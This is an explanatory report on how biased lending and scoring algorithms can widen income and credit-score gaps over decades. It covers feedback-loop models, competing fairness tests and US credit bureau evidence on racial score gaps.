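# Long-term economic effects of algorithmic unfairness: feedback loops and inequality over decades

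## From a biased decision to a lasting income gap

Algorithmic unfairness is a systematic disadvantage that a computerised decision rule places on some people or groups without adequate justification. Lenders, employers, police forces, courts and advertisers use computerised rules to score or rank people, and a single decision can affect someone's income for years. Economists and computer scientists have studied single decisions closely, but they know much less about the effects of repeated decisions over a working life or across generations. Nobody has yet followed one algorithm's effect on inequality for decades. The evidence consists of measurements that each cover a few years and models that project the effects over longer periods than anyone has measured.

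### One refused loan

A small-firm owner asks her bank for a loan. The bank computes a credit score for each applicant and lends only to those above a cutoff. Her score is just below it, while another owner scores just above it and gets a loan. The two hardly differ before the decision, so a difference in their later incomes shows roughly what the refusal cost her.

*Credit, Income, and Income Inequality* (Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena, 2020) makes this comparison using 61,863 loan applications from 15,628 business owners to one large European bank between 2002 and 2016. Owners just above the cutoff had incomes about 6% higher than owners just below it after one and three years, and about 11% higher after five. The effect faded from the sixth year. The accepted owners put the money into their businesses, which grew faster, and poorer owners gained the most. The later journal version, *Credit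 and entrepreneurs' income* (Delis, Fringuellotti and colleagues, 2025), has the same 11% figure.

The study estimates what a refusal costs an applicant financially, whether or not the refusal was fair, and does not show that the bank was biased. The estimate applies only to marginal applicants, those close enough to the cutoff that a slightly different rule would change the decision. The sample includes only owners who applied repeatedly, had no other bank and stayed in business throughout, and all of them got at least one loan. Owners whose firms closed after a refusal are missing from the data, so the estimate may leave out the people whom refusals hurt the most.

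*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) gives some idea of how a loan decision may affect an applicant's next application. It reports an experiment with a South African company that made small four-month loans at an interest rate of 200% a year. Loan officers identified rejected applicants who had come close to approval, and a computer randomly selected some of them to be approved. The officers followed the computer's instructions in 53% of cases. Six to twelve months later, the applicants it had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have work than those it had not. They also earned more, by around 16% of the median income, although the statistical evidence for that is weaker, and they reported somewhat more stress.

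These applicants were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit score after one year, and 6.7 points more likely after two. Applicants with a score had a 19% higher chance of approval in that market. Multiplying these figures suggests that a refusal lowered the chance of approval next time by between 1% and 2%, or by nearly 3% after allowing for the loan officers who ignored the computer. This estimate is rough because the experiment did not randomise who had a score, so the 19% is only a correlation. It still uses measured data to link one refusal to the next, but the effect is small and the typical loan was only $127.

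### What counts as unfair

A bank sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts, so it cannot tell from its own repayment data which refusals were wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders often drop rejected applicants and evaluate the credit score only on approved ones, which can be misleading, as *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) explains. The paper instead uses applicants' other debts, since more than 90% of them had some other loan on their credit report. Rejected applicants defaulted more often on those loans, so the refusals had some basis on average, although some of the people refused would have repaid.

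A lender can also treat her unfairly through the score itself. In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker has imperfect information about a person, so they judge her partly by her group's average or by how predictable her group is. A lender can do this without any hostility toward the group, and it can be profitable.

Three tests for unfairness come up again and again:

- Calibration holds if people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted outcome, whatever their group.
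- Demographic parity holds if the rule accepts each group at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity holds if the rule accepts people who would succeed at the same rate in each group.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, compared with 40 of every 100 in group B, and that the lender can identify these people exactly and lends only to them. Its decisions satisfy calibration and equal opportunity but not demographic parity. To lend to 50 of every 100 applicants in each group, the lender would have to refuse ten people in A who would repay and accept ten in B who would default. That would achieve demographic parity but violate equal opportunity, because some good borrowers in A would be refused loans.

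Because real predictions contain errors, even fairness tests that measure only accuracy can conflict. The standard example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS satisfied calibration, yet among defendants who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* and note that designers must choose among the tests with little guidance.

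### How a gap builds up

A feedback loop is a process in which a decision changes the people or records on which later decisions are based. It is tempting to assume that an income gap can only build up through such a loop. A short calculation shows otherwise. Let the gap be the percentage by which one group's average income falls short of another's, and let one period be one generation:

**next gap = (p + k) × present gap + b**

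Here b is the initial bias, the gap that biased decisions add in each generation before any feedback. Persistence, p, is the share of an existing gap that would survive into the next generation even without further biased decisions, for instance because parents with less money pass less on. Feedback strength, k, is the additional gap that decisions create in the next generation for each unit of the current gap. The formula is illustrative, as are the numbers below, which nobody has estimated.

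If b is 2%, p is 0.6 and k is zero, the gap starts at 2%. In the next generation, 60% of it survives and biased decisions add another 2%, which makes 3.2%. The gap then grows to 3.9% and 4.4%, and eventually levels off near 5%, because 60% of 5% is 3% and the new bias adds back the other 2%. This level is called the steady state. In general it equals b divided by (1 − p − k), as long as p + k is below 1.

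So the gap has reached two and a half times the size of the bias without any feedback, because unfair decisions kept coming while the damage from the old ones faded slowly.

Now raise k to 0.2. The gap settles at 10%, twice as high. The difference between the two cases becomes larger still once the bias ends and b drops to zero:

| | No feedback (k = 0) | Feedback (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the bias ends | 5.0% | 10.0% |
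| One generation later | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Two generations later | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Three generations later | 1.1% | 5.1% |

In the right-hand column, the decision-makers have stopped adding bias, but the gap persists because they still respond to incomes and records shaped by the old bias. If they stopped that response at the same time, the 10% gap would shrink to 2.2% in three generations. Removing a bias and removing its feedback are therefore different policies with quite different results. They are hard to tell apart from outside because an observer of the shrinking gap sees only the sum p + k.

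When p + k equals 1, the whole gap carries over to the next generation and new bias adds to it. If b is 2%, the gap grows from 2% to 4% to 6% and never levels off. When p + k is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before. Ending the bias would not close the gap in either case, since at 1 it would stay the same size and above 1 it would keep growing.

Real income gaps cannot grow forever, if only because nobody can fall more than 100% behind. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that saturation can stabilise a feedback loop that would otherwise grow without limit. It also states that reinforcing feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, which seems too strong. The formula above is linear and has reinforcing feedback when k is 0.2, but the gap settles at 10% because it fades faster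 than the feedback rebuilds it.

A b of 2% is probably too high for lending alone. If a wrongful refusal costs someone about 10% of her income, a lender would have to wrongly refuse one in five members of a group to lower the group's average by 2%, and the loss would have to last a generation. At the European bank, the loss was fading by year six. Several kinds of biased decision might together add up to 2%, but that is a guess. It is just as hard to estimate p from studies of this length. If a generation is thirty years, a p of 0.6 means less than 2% of the gap disappears each year, and a study of five or six years could easily miss such a slow change.

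### What the decision changes

A single number for feedback doesn't show how the feedback works. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops by what the decision changes. They then simulated each loop separately for a website that recommends videos to 1,000 users in two groups. The table shows their lending examples beside the results of the video simulation.

| What the decision changes | Example in lending | Result in the video simulation |
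|---|---|---|
| Who is sampled | People stop applying after refusals | One group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| The person | A decision alters someone's real ability to repay | The groups' interests move further apart |
| The recorded features | Repayment raises a credit score, default lowers it | An initial underestimate of one group disappears |
| The recorded outcomes | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | Predictions end up too high for one group and too low for the other |
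| The model | The lender retrains only on people it accepted | Errors vanish quickly for one group and slowly for the other |

All five can operate at once in lending. The South African applicants show two of them, a change in the person (keeping a job) and a change in the recorded features (gaining a credit score). The difference matters because a lender can correct a file quickly, but the correction won't restore a lost job or investment. Someone may also have recovered completely while an old record still counts against her.

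Selective labels do their harm when the lender changes its model, because its past refusals determine what data it will have next year. Predictive policing has a similar problem: patrols produce crime records that then lead to more patrols.

Surprisingly, the loop involving recorded features removed a bias. The website had underestimated one group's interest, and the underestimate disappeared as accurate new information came in. Pagan and colleagues are right that a loop can help as well as hurt. But it is doubtful that lending works this way, because a lender gets no repayment record from people it refuses, so those it underestimates most have the least chance to prove it wrong. The results also come from simulations of video recommendations with invented starting values, so they show that the mechanisms are possible but not how large their effects would be in any economy.

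### Fairness tests and welfare tests

*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) uses an invented case to distinguish two ways of judging an algorithm, which Kasy calls the fairness paradigm and the welfare paradigm. In this case, a company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because the algorithm predicts that she is more likely to have children and that he is more likely to have elderly relatives to care for. An economist examines the system and finds no discrimination, because it maximises profit as intended.

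Most fairness tests check whether people of equal merit are treated equally, where merit means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as productivity or repayment. A welfare test measures how the decisions affect how well off people are. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) use M for what the lender cares about (whether the applicant repays) and Y for what the applicant cares about (her income). A fairness test can be run without measuring Y.

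For a welfare test, an analyst estimates each person's Y with the loan and without it, works out who gets loans under a given rule, and adds up the results with a stated weight on each person. In symbols, if d(X) is the chance that the rule accepts someone with characteristics X, social welfare is the average over all applicants of

d(X) × E[v(Y¹) | X] + (1 − d(X)) × E[v(Y⁰) | X]

where Y¹ is income with the loan, Y⁰ is income without it, and E[…| X] means the expected value for people with those characteristics. The function v contains the value judgement. If v is the logarithm, an extra euro for someone on €20,000 counts four times as much as an extra euro for someone on €80,000.

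The lending example from earlier shows how the two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose the lender used to know nothing about its applicants and lent to half of each group by lottery. It then buys a perfect predictor and lends to 60 in every 100 applicants in group A and 40 in every 100 in group B. Equal opportunity holds both before and after the change. But acceptance rates, which were equal, are now 20 points apart, and if a loan raises income by 10%, average incomes have also moved about 2% apart. Demographic parity would detect the gap in acceptance rates, but it doesn't measure how the loans affect people.

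The predictor is not necessarily harmful. More of the people who can repay now get credit, and a loan that ends in default may leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have. A welfare test might well favour the predictor. Kasy and Abebe criticise the usual fairness tests for leaving out these effects on welfare.

The recurrence shows why this matters in the long run. A perfectly accurate rule adds no bias of its own, so b is zero. But if group B repays less often because it is already poorer, the accurate rule turns the existing gap into new refusals, which create a further gap. The recurrence represents this effect with k. A test that compares people of equal merit can detect b but not k.

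Kasy also proves that the less profit a firm loses to mistaken decisions, the closer it must come to equal error rates across groups. He infers that algorithmic bias may not be a central cause of racial inequality, to the extent that firms maximise profits and predict well. The proof is sound, but a small group can still face a much higher error rate when a firm predicts well. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from a minority, with half of each group able to repay. If it makes mistakes about only 20 people, it is 98% accurate. But if all 20 are minority applicants who would have repaid, it wrongly refuses one in five of the minority's good borrowers and none of the majority's. Kasy also lists reasons why firms predict less well than this, including selective labels, so fairness tests are still needed.

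Narayanan argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a hazy connection with what happens to people. This goes too far for lending, where the financial cost of a refusal has been measured and unequal rates of wrongful refusal lead fairly directly to unequal incomes. His point is stronger where nobody knows what a decision is worth to the person, or whether the tool predicts anything. He says this of much hiring software, whose vendors offer audits for bias but, as far as he knows, none that test whether the product works.

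The timing of fairness tests is also a problem. Developers usually run them after training a model and before anyone uses it. In *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, Zezulka and Genin (2023) describe a plan by Austria's employment service to predict unemployed people's job prospects and concentrate support on the middle group, leaving little for those with good or poor prospects. The model included an "obligation to care" variable that could count against women but not men. Even if every prediction were correct, withholding help from women with poor prospects could keep them out of work for longer. Tests on the old data would not reveal this harm, because it has not happened yet. Zezulka and Genin want agencies to forecast how such a system would change the gap before adopting it.

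Forecasts of this kind, like all welfare tests, depend on what would have happened to the same person under the opposite decision. This is very hard to find out when lenders follow a strict rule. If a bank never lends to anyone with a certain score, it has no borrowers with that score to compare with the people it refused. The European study got around this by looking at applicants close to the cutoff, and the South African one by having a computer overrule some refusals at random. Both therefore describe people whom a lender nearly accepted. Neither shows whether a loan would have helped someone far below the cutoff grow a business or left her with a debt she could not repay.

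## A lending model with fairness rules and changing credit scores

A rule that gives a disadvantaged group more loans could hurt that group, because some of the loans end in default. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built a simple model to work out when this happens. Much of the later research on the long-run effects of fairness rules builds on it.

### Two cutoffs

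In the model, a bank receives applications from two groups, A and B. Group A is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have high credit scores. People with score x repay with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score and does not depend on the group. The bank earns a fixed amount when a borrower repays, loses a fixed amount when one defaults, and lends to everyone above a cutoff. Then the scores change: repayment adds g points, default takes away d points, and a refusal changes nothing. For someone with score x who gets a loan, the expected change is

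**Δ(x) = g × ρ(x) − d × (1 − ρ(x))**

The change in a group's mean score is the sum of Δ(x) over all scores x, with each Δ(x) weighted by the share of the group that has score x and gets a loan.

Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. The bank needs four repayments to cover one default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Suppose also that a default lowers the borrower's credit score by 150 points and a repayment raises it by 75. She needs two repayments to make up for one default, so a loan raises her expected score if her chance of repaying is above 67%.

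| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit (1 = profit on a repaid loan) | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.50 | +52.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 67% | −0.67 | 0 |
| 60% | −1.00 | −15 |
| 50% | −1.50 | −37.5 |

People with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying lose out when the bank refuses them a loan, since it would raise their credit scores on average, but the bank would lose money on it. Below 67%, a loan lowers scores on average. Even so, six in ten people with a 60% chance of repaying would repay and gain from the loan, but the bank can't identify them in advance.

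Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's cutoff is the higher of the two, because a bank risks the whole loan to earn the interest, so a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's mean score. This assumption won't hold for every lender. If interest is so high that a repaid loan earns as much as a default costs, the lender breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment and will lend to people whose scores are likely to fall.

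### The outcome curve

The outcome curve plots the change in a group's mean credit score against the share of the group that gets a loan. In an invented example, group A has five equal parts, whose members have a 90%, 75%, 60%, 50% and 30% chance of repaying. The bank starts with the applicants most likely to repay and works down.

| Share of group A that gets a loan | Change in mean score | Region of the curve |
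|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | Profit-maximising choice |
| 40% | +14.25 | Improvement (the peak) |
| 60% | +11.25 | Improvement |
| 80% | +3.75 | Relative harm |
| 100% | −12.75 | Active harm |

At lending rates up to 62%, group A's mean score rises more than it would if the bank maximised profit. From 62% to about 85%, the score still rises, but by less than under profit maximisation, which is relative harm. Above that, the score falls, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

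Where a fairness rule puts group A on this curve depends on the other group. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people in group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. A profit-maximising bank lends to 80% of B and 20% of A. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. If the groups are equally large, the rule helps A, because the most profitable share is 40%, which is also the best possible share for A. But if A makes up only 18% of applicants, the bank would rather make some bad loans in A than give up good ones in B, so it lends to 80% of both groups. The rule then hurts A, whose mean score rises by 3.75 points instead of 10.5.

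Equal opportunity is often more cautious because it counts only the people who would repay. It can even give group A fewer loans than profit maximisation does. This happens when inequality within A is so high that most of its good borrowers have high scores, and the bank already accepts a larger share of them than of B's good borrowers. Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each do harm in cases where the other helps.

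Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could also directly maximise the disadvantaged group's credit score gain, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, lending to 40% of group A would halve the bank's profit from that group.

"Improvement" on the curve is measured only against a group's own past. Under profit maximisation in the example, A's mean score rises by 10.5 points and B's by 42, so the gap widens by 31.5 points in one round. All of that widening comes from feedback (k), since the bank has judged everyone's chances correctly.

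### Credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003 that the US Federal Reserve had compiled. The scores ran from 300 to 850, and a default meant falling at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They took the score distributions and repayment rates of black and white borrowers from the data and assumed the rest, including the 75 points gained for repayment and the 150 lost for default.

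When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, profit maximisation and equal opportunity raised the black group's mean score by similar amounts, while demographic parity lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, and none of the rules lowered the group's mean score. A bank that cautious refuses many people who would gain from a loan, so a fairness rule can help more of them. The experiment involved no actual lending decisions. It shows that demographic parity could do harm with realistic score distributions, if the assumed score changes are about right.

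The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates how likely group A is to repay. For example, if an applicant has an 88% chance of repaying but the bank estimates 78%, it refuses her, even though a loan would have raised her score by 48 points on average. Liu and colleagues prove that such errors reduce lending to the group under profit maximisation and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. The bank therefore starts further below the peak, so a rule that pushes it to lend more is less likely to take lending past that point.

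The model covers one round of lending, and its authors think general economic conditions might matter more than the bank's choices over longer periods. It also treats refusal as harmless. If a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying, and much of what the model counts as overlending would no longer look like a mistake. Credit scores measure what lenders care about, and a loan can improve a borrower's job prospects or income even if her score later falls.

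### Many rounds of lending

Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations in which D'Amour and colleagues ran the lending model for many rounds. They found that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity every year and still violate it over the whole period. An auditor who checked each year separately would miss the violation. Suppose the bank accepts 50% of good borrowers from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If group A has 80 good borrowers in the first year and 20 in the second, the bank accepts 58 of the 100. If group B has 20 and then 80, it accepts 82.

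Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, track how lending decisions change the share of each group that is able to repay. In their model, a loan may make people better able to repay, or it may reduce their motivation to stay creditworthy.

Whether generous lending helps a group in the long run depends on whether loans do more to improve people's ability to repay or to reduce their motivation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people who can repay will still be able to next time if they get a loan, but only 70% if they don't. Among people who can't repay, 40% become able to after a loan and 20% after a refusal. A lender that accepts 80% of people who can repay and 20% of those who can't brings the group to a steady state in which 63% can repay. A stricter lender that accepts 60% and 10% brings it to 55%. If the effects of loans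 and refusals are swapped, so that loans reduce motivation, the generous lender's steady state is 58% and the strict lender's is 63%.

In this model, the lender raises its cutoff for a group when fewer of its members can repay. This widens the gap between groups if loans help borrowers get ahead (the leg-up effect, where k is positive) and narrows it if loans reduce their motivation (k is negative). According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, fairness rules help only when the leg-up effect is stronger than the loss of motivation. The leg-up effect is probably stronger for loans near the cutoff, since approved applicants in both the European and the South African study did better afterwards. Lost motivation matters more in models where workers choose whether to invest in skills.

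Refused applicants may also stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a simulation of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, in which the men start out wealthier. The table shows the results for a learning algorithm that anticipates how people will respond to its decisions.

| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap (simulator's units) |
|---|---|---|
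| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for violating equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The equal opportunity penalty made little difference because the lender soon met the target and went back to maximising profit. Men ended up filing four times as many applications as women and getting four times as many loans per person. Penalising the wealth gap itself nearly closed it but cut profit by about a third. However, borrowers in this simulation lose nothing when they default, so lending can't cause them the harm that worried Liu and colleagues. This may make generous lending look better than it is.

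### When a fairer rule also pays the lender

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer rule eventually benefits both the lender and borrowers. In their model, the lender chooses how much weight to give fairness, which in the main case means keeping the worse-off group's refusal rate low. It makes one round of loans, credit scores change, and it applies the same rule again. Fairness costs the lender money in the first round but may earn it money in the second.

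The condition is that accepting a disadvantaged applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point must leave her, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused her. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying is at this point. If she repays, her chance next time might be 88%, and the lender can expect to earn 0.40 on her second loan (where 1 is again the profit on a repaid loan). If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. The expected second-round profit is 80% of 0.40, or 0.32, compared with zero if the lender had refused her first application. The lender therefore gains by setting the cutoff slightly below break-even. For a lender that counts only its profits and losses on loans, the condition holds whenever repayment raises scores.

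Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the 2003 data, assuming that a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns. The profit-maximising cutoff for Black applicants was a score of about 655. For every cutoff between about 580 and 655, some fairer rule was at least as good for both sides in the second round and better for one. The cutoff for white applicants did not need to change.

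The result leaves out the lender's first-round losses, which are tiny for applicants just below break-even but grow quickly as the chance of repayment falls. On an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, the lender expects to lose 0.50, and if repaying lifts her chance to 78%, it still expects to lose money on the next loan. "Better for borrowers" here means fewer refusals, which is not the same as higher scores. The lender also stopped benefiting when fairness meant equal refusal rates, because it then refused more white applicants too, and they were the large majority.

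More troublingly, a lender can gain because borrowers do worse if it judges itself by accuracy and so counts refusing a good borrower as an error. Suppose repayment never raises a score and default lowers it. If the lender refuses someone with a 50% chance of repaying, it is wrong half the time. If it lends to her and she defaults, her chance might drop to 20%, and refusing her next time would be wrong only one time in five. In a simulation with these assumptions, lending to more Black applicants improved the lender's accuracy while their ability to repay fell. There was no such gain for a lender that counted only money.

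Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure the share of profit a lender gives up in the worst case to keep the groups' mean scores close together. In a single round, this price can be almost the entire profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, it can fall close to zero when the lender accepts everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise. This includes the people between 67% and 80% in the earlier example, whom Jabbari and Wang call investment candidates. The lender loses money on them at first, but their scores rise until they become profitable.

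One version of the proof assumes that these borrowers hardly ever default, which is hard to reconcile with their being unprofitable. A lender loses money on someone who defaults 1% of the time only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. In simulations with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy did earn more than the alternatives and narrow the gap, although the set-up did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

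This result and the one on break-even applicants both depend on the borrower returning to the lender that took the early risk, so competition could undo them. If she borrows from a rival once her score improves, the rival gets the profit that would have offset the first lender's loss.

### Learning only from accepted applicants

A lender that wants to follow any of these rules has to know who would have repaid, but it can't observe this for applicants it refused, a problem known as selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if a lender checks equal opportunity using only the applicants it accepted, it will always measure a gap of zero between groups, whatever the true gap is, because it will find that it accepted 100% of the good borrowers in each group.

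The proposed method estimates the missing outcomes of refused applicants from those of similar accepted applicants, and encourages the lender to accept some people it is unsure about. In a simulated loan market, an algorithm that only maximised profit accepted good borrowers from the two groups at rates 38 percentage points apart. Three existing methods for limiting unfairness, which used data only on accepted applicants, left gaps of 30 to 41 points, while the proposed method reduced the gap to 3 points.

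The new method cut the lender's earnings by about 60%. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money, and the profit-maximising one finished with 1,625, compared with 1,246 under the new method. The theory also requires that every kind of applicant the lender refuses had some chance of a loan at some point, which a bank with a strict cutoff doesn't offer. A variant that always refused the applicants it was least inclined to accept still did better than this requirement might suggest, with a gap of 5 points and 1,326 units at the end.

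## US credit scores from early adulthood to age 60

The lending models simulate credit scores over rounds of loans. Some of the best evidence on real scores over an adult life comes from *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), which linked a major credit bureau's files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. The data include a snapshot of each file every four years from 2004 to 2020. Part of the data is a 1% sample of Americans of all ages. The rest covers people born between 1978 and 1985 and includes their parents' incomes.

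The score in these files is VantageScore 4.0, which runs from 300 to 850. It predicts whether someone will become delinquent (at least 90 days behind on any account) within two years. Credit bureaus are not allowed to use race, income, address or age to calculate it.

| Group | Mean score in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Asian | 746 |
| White | 719 |
| Hispanic | 670 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 641 |
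| Black | 621 |
| Parents in the top fifth of incomes (ages 35–42) | 740 |
| Parents in the bottom fifth of incomes (ages 35–42) | 630 |

Lenders typically treat a credit score above 660 as "prime". The median score is 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans. Parental income explains only part of the difference. Black people whose parents earned more than 90% of families have about the same average score as white people whose parents earned more than 25% of families.

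### A gap that barely changes with age

In 2020 the credit score gap between Black and white Americans was 95 points at age 25, 97 at ages 30 and 35, and 92 at age 60. These figures compare different people, born between about 1960 and 1995, so the gap among today's young adults could be larger or smaller when they reach 60. However, the gap among 40-year-olds changed little between cohorts, from 91 points in 2004 to 94 in 2020.

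Bakker and colleagues also followed the same individuals over time, sorting people in their twenties into fifths by their 2008 scores and checking their scores again in 2020. The second and fourth fifths started 134 points apart and were still 122 points apart in 2020, which is 91% of the original gap. Late payments stay on a US credit report for seven years, so those behind the 2008 scores had disappeared long before 2020, and newer information must account for most of the later gap.

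It is easy to read these figures as evidence of a feedback loop in which low scores lead to refusals and refusals keep scores low. But a gap can stay the same for other reasons. The recurrence from the first section shows this if one period is five years and the last term includes anything that adds to the gap from outside, such as unequal incomes, as well as biased decisions. All three rows below produce a steady gap of 95 points:

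| Persistence (p) | Feedback (k) | Points added from outside in each period | What keeps the gap at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.5 | Old differences fade slowly |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 9.5 | Lenders' responses to low scores rebuild part of the gap |
| 0.5 | 0 | 47.5 | Unequal circumstances recreate half the gap each time |

These numbers are invented, but no amount of real data on the size of the gap would show which row is closest to the truth. Tracking individuals wouldn't show it either, because the 91% combines persistence, feedback and new differences that arose along the way. Measuring feedback requires an event that changes someone's credit record without changing the person, such as a law that erases old defaults.

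### Two tests of bias that disagree

Bakker and colleagues tested the score's calibration by checking whether people with equal scores in 2016 were equally likely to become delinquent by 2020. Among people who scored 650 in 2016 and were aged 35–42 in 2020, 61% of Black borrowers became delinquent, compared with 52% of Hispanic, 47% of white and 39% of Asian borrowers. The rate was also higher for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes (54%) than for those whose parents were in the top fifth (43%).

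So the score is miscalibrated. It understates the difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers, whereas critics of credit scoring might expect it to overstate the difference. Bakker and colleagues estimate that using race to predict more accurately would widen the score gap from about 100 points to about 130.

The company behind VantageScore reported in 2022 that its score showed no such difference. It did not know each borrower's race, so it used the racial make-up of their ZIP code. Bakker and colleagues got the same result with ZIP codes, but found the difference when they used each person's own race.

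The balance test compares the earlier credit scores of people who turned out equally reliable. By this test, the scores are biased against Black borrowers. Among people who avoided delinquency between 2016 and 2020, Black borrowers had started with scores 75 points lower than white borrowers. Among those who became delinquent, the difference was 39 points.

Both results can be true. Suppose a score has only two values, high and low, and is perfectly calibrated, so that in either group 90% of people with a high score and 50% of people with a low score pay on time. Suppose also that 80 of every 100 people in group A have the high score, compared with 40 of every 100 in group B.

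| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable payers with a high score | 72 | 36 |
| Reliable payers with a low score | 10 | 30 |
| Share of reliable payers who have a low score | 12% | 45% |

The formula treats the two groups identically, but reliable payers in B are almost four times as likely to have a low score. Raising B's scores would help them but would break calibration. The real score is already miscalibrated in that direction, so correcting either problem would worsen the other. The same conflict arose with the COMPAS score used in courts. A score can pass both tests only if the groups become delinquent at the same rate or if it predicts perfectly.

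The calibration result is good evidence that the formula doesn't make Black borrowers look riskier than they turn out to be. It doesn't show why they become delinquent more often, or whether a low score contributed by making their credit more expensive. It also doesn't rule out bias by the loan officers who use the score, and Bakker and colleagues cite many studies that found racial gaps in lending where officers had discretion. Delinquency may also be an imperfect outcome to test the score against, because falling behind on a phone bill is not the same as defaulting on the next loan.

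The balance result implies that a lender with a single cutoff would refuse a larger share of reliable payers in the lower-scoring group than in the higher-scoring one, which violates equal opportunity. But any imperfect score will tend to produce this pattern when groups differ in how often they become delinquent, so we can't conclude from it that the formula is defective. For long-term inequality, the balance test is probably the more informative of the two tests, because it concerns people who would have repaid a loan and may lose the chance to build a business or a credit record.

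### Where the gap begins

About 91% of Americans, and 94% of Black Americans, have a credit file by age 30. At that age, Black people have an average of 10 accounts and white people 11. They differ much more in repayment. By age 30, 73% of Black people had been delinquent in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white people.

Bakker and colleagues reweighted the Black people in their sample so that their credit files resembled those of white people in one respect after another. Matching how often parents had added their children to a credit card removed 12% of the racial gap in credit scores. Matching the age and type of the first account removed another 1%, and matching delinquencies another 65%.

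Many of these delinquencies did not involve loans. The most common were unpaid bills that companies had passed to debt collectors, mostly for phones, television, electricity and gas, with average balances under $1,000. Medical bills came next. Companies usually offer everyone the same terms for such services, so biased lending is unlikely to have created most of the gap at this age. Lenders can still prolong the gap, because missing a bill at 23 can raise the cost of a car loan at 26.

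People with less money miss more payments, but income differences explain only about 15% of the delinquency gap between Black and white people in their twenties. Bakker and colleagues found that each one-percentile rise in income went with a delinquency rate 0.35 percentage points lower. The two groups were about 16 percentiles apart in income, which would explain a gap of 5.5 points, but the actual gap was 37 points. With detailed data on wealth, available for about 7,200 people, the explained share rose to 33%. For gaps by race, parental income and hometown, estimates of the explained share range from about 10% to 35%.

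Bakker and colleagues call these figures upper bounds because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that help them pay on time, and a simple comparison attributes the effects of those advantages to income. But the figures could also be too low, because annual income doesn't show a month without wages, and errors in a wealth survey make wealth look less important than it is. When they used incomes from 2004 to 2020 to explain delinquency after 2016, the share explained rose to 36% for race and 45% for parental income. It seems safer to treat 35% as a rough estimate than as a ceiling.

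They also stress that the racial gap in delinquency was still 37 points among people who earned over $300,000 every year, but that group contained only 4,100 people. Among the 232,000 who earned over $100,000 every year, the gap was 22 points, which suggests that money matters more than the result for the smaller group implies. Still, a shortage of cash does not easily explain a 22-point gap among people with steady high incomes.

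Where people grow up seems to explain some of the rest. Bakker and colleagues studied 5.2 million people whose parents had moved between counties exactly once. Families who choose a better area may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared children who made similar moves at different ages. Each extra year of childhood in a county where delinquency was 1 percentage point lower reduced a person's adult delinquency rate by about 0.02 points. At that rate, if two sisters born five years apart move as children to a county where delinquency is 10 points lower, the younger would be about 1 point less likely than the older to become delinquent.

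These yearly effects add up to about 52% of the differences between hometowns. Comparing siblings produced almost the same estimate, which makes it less likely that the result reflects the kind of families who move early. Moves before birth or after about age 25 showed no such pattern. Adult income accounted for only about a tenth of the effect, so most of it must come through something other than earnings.

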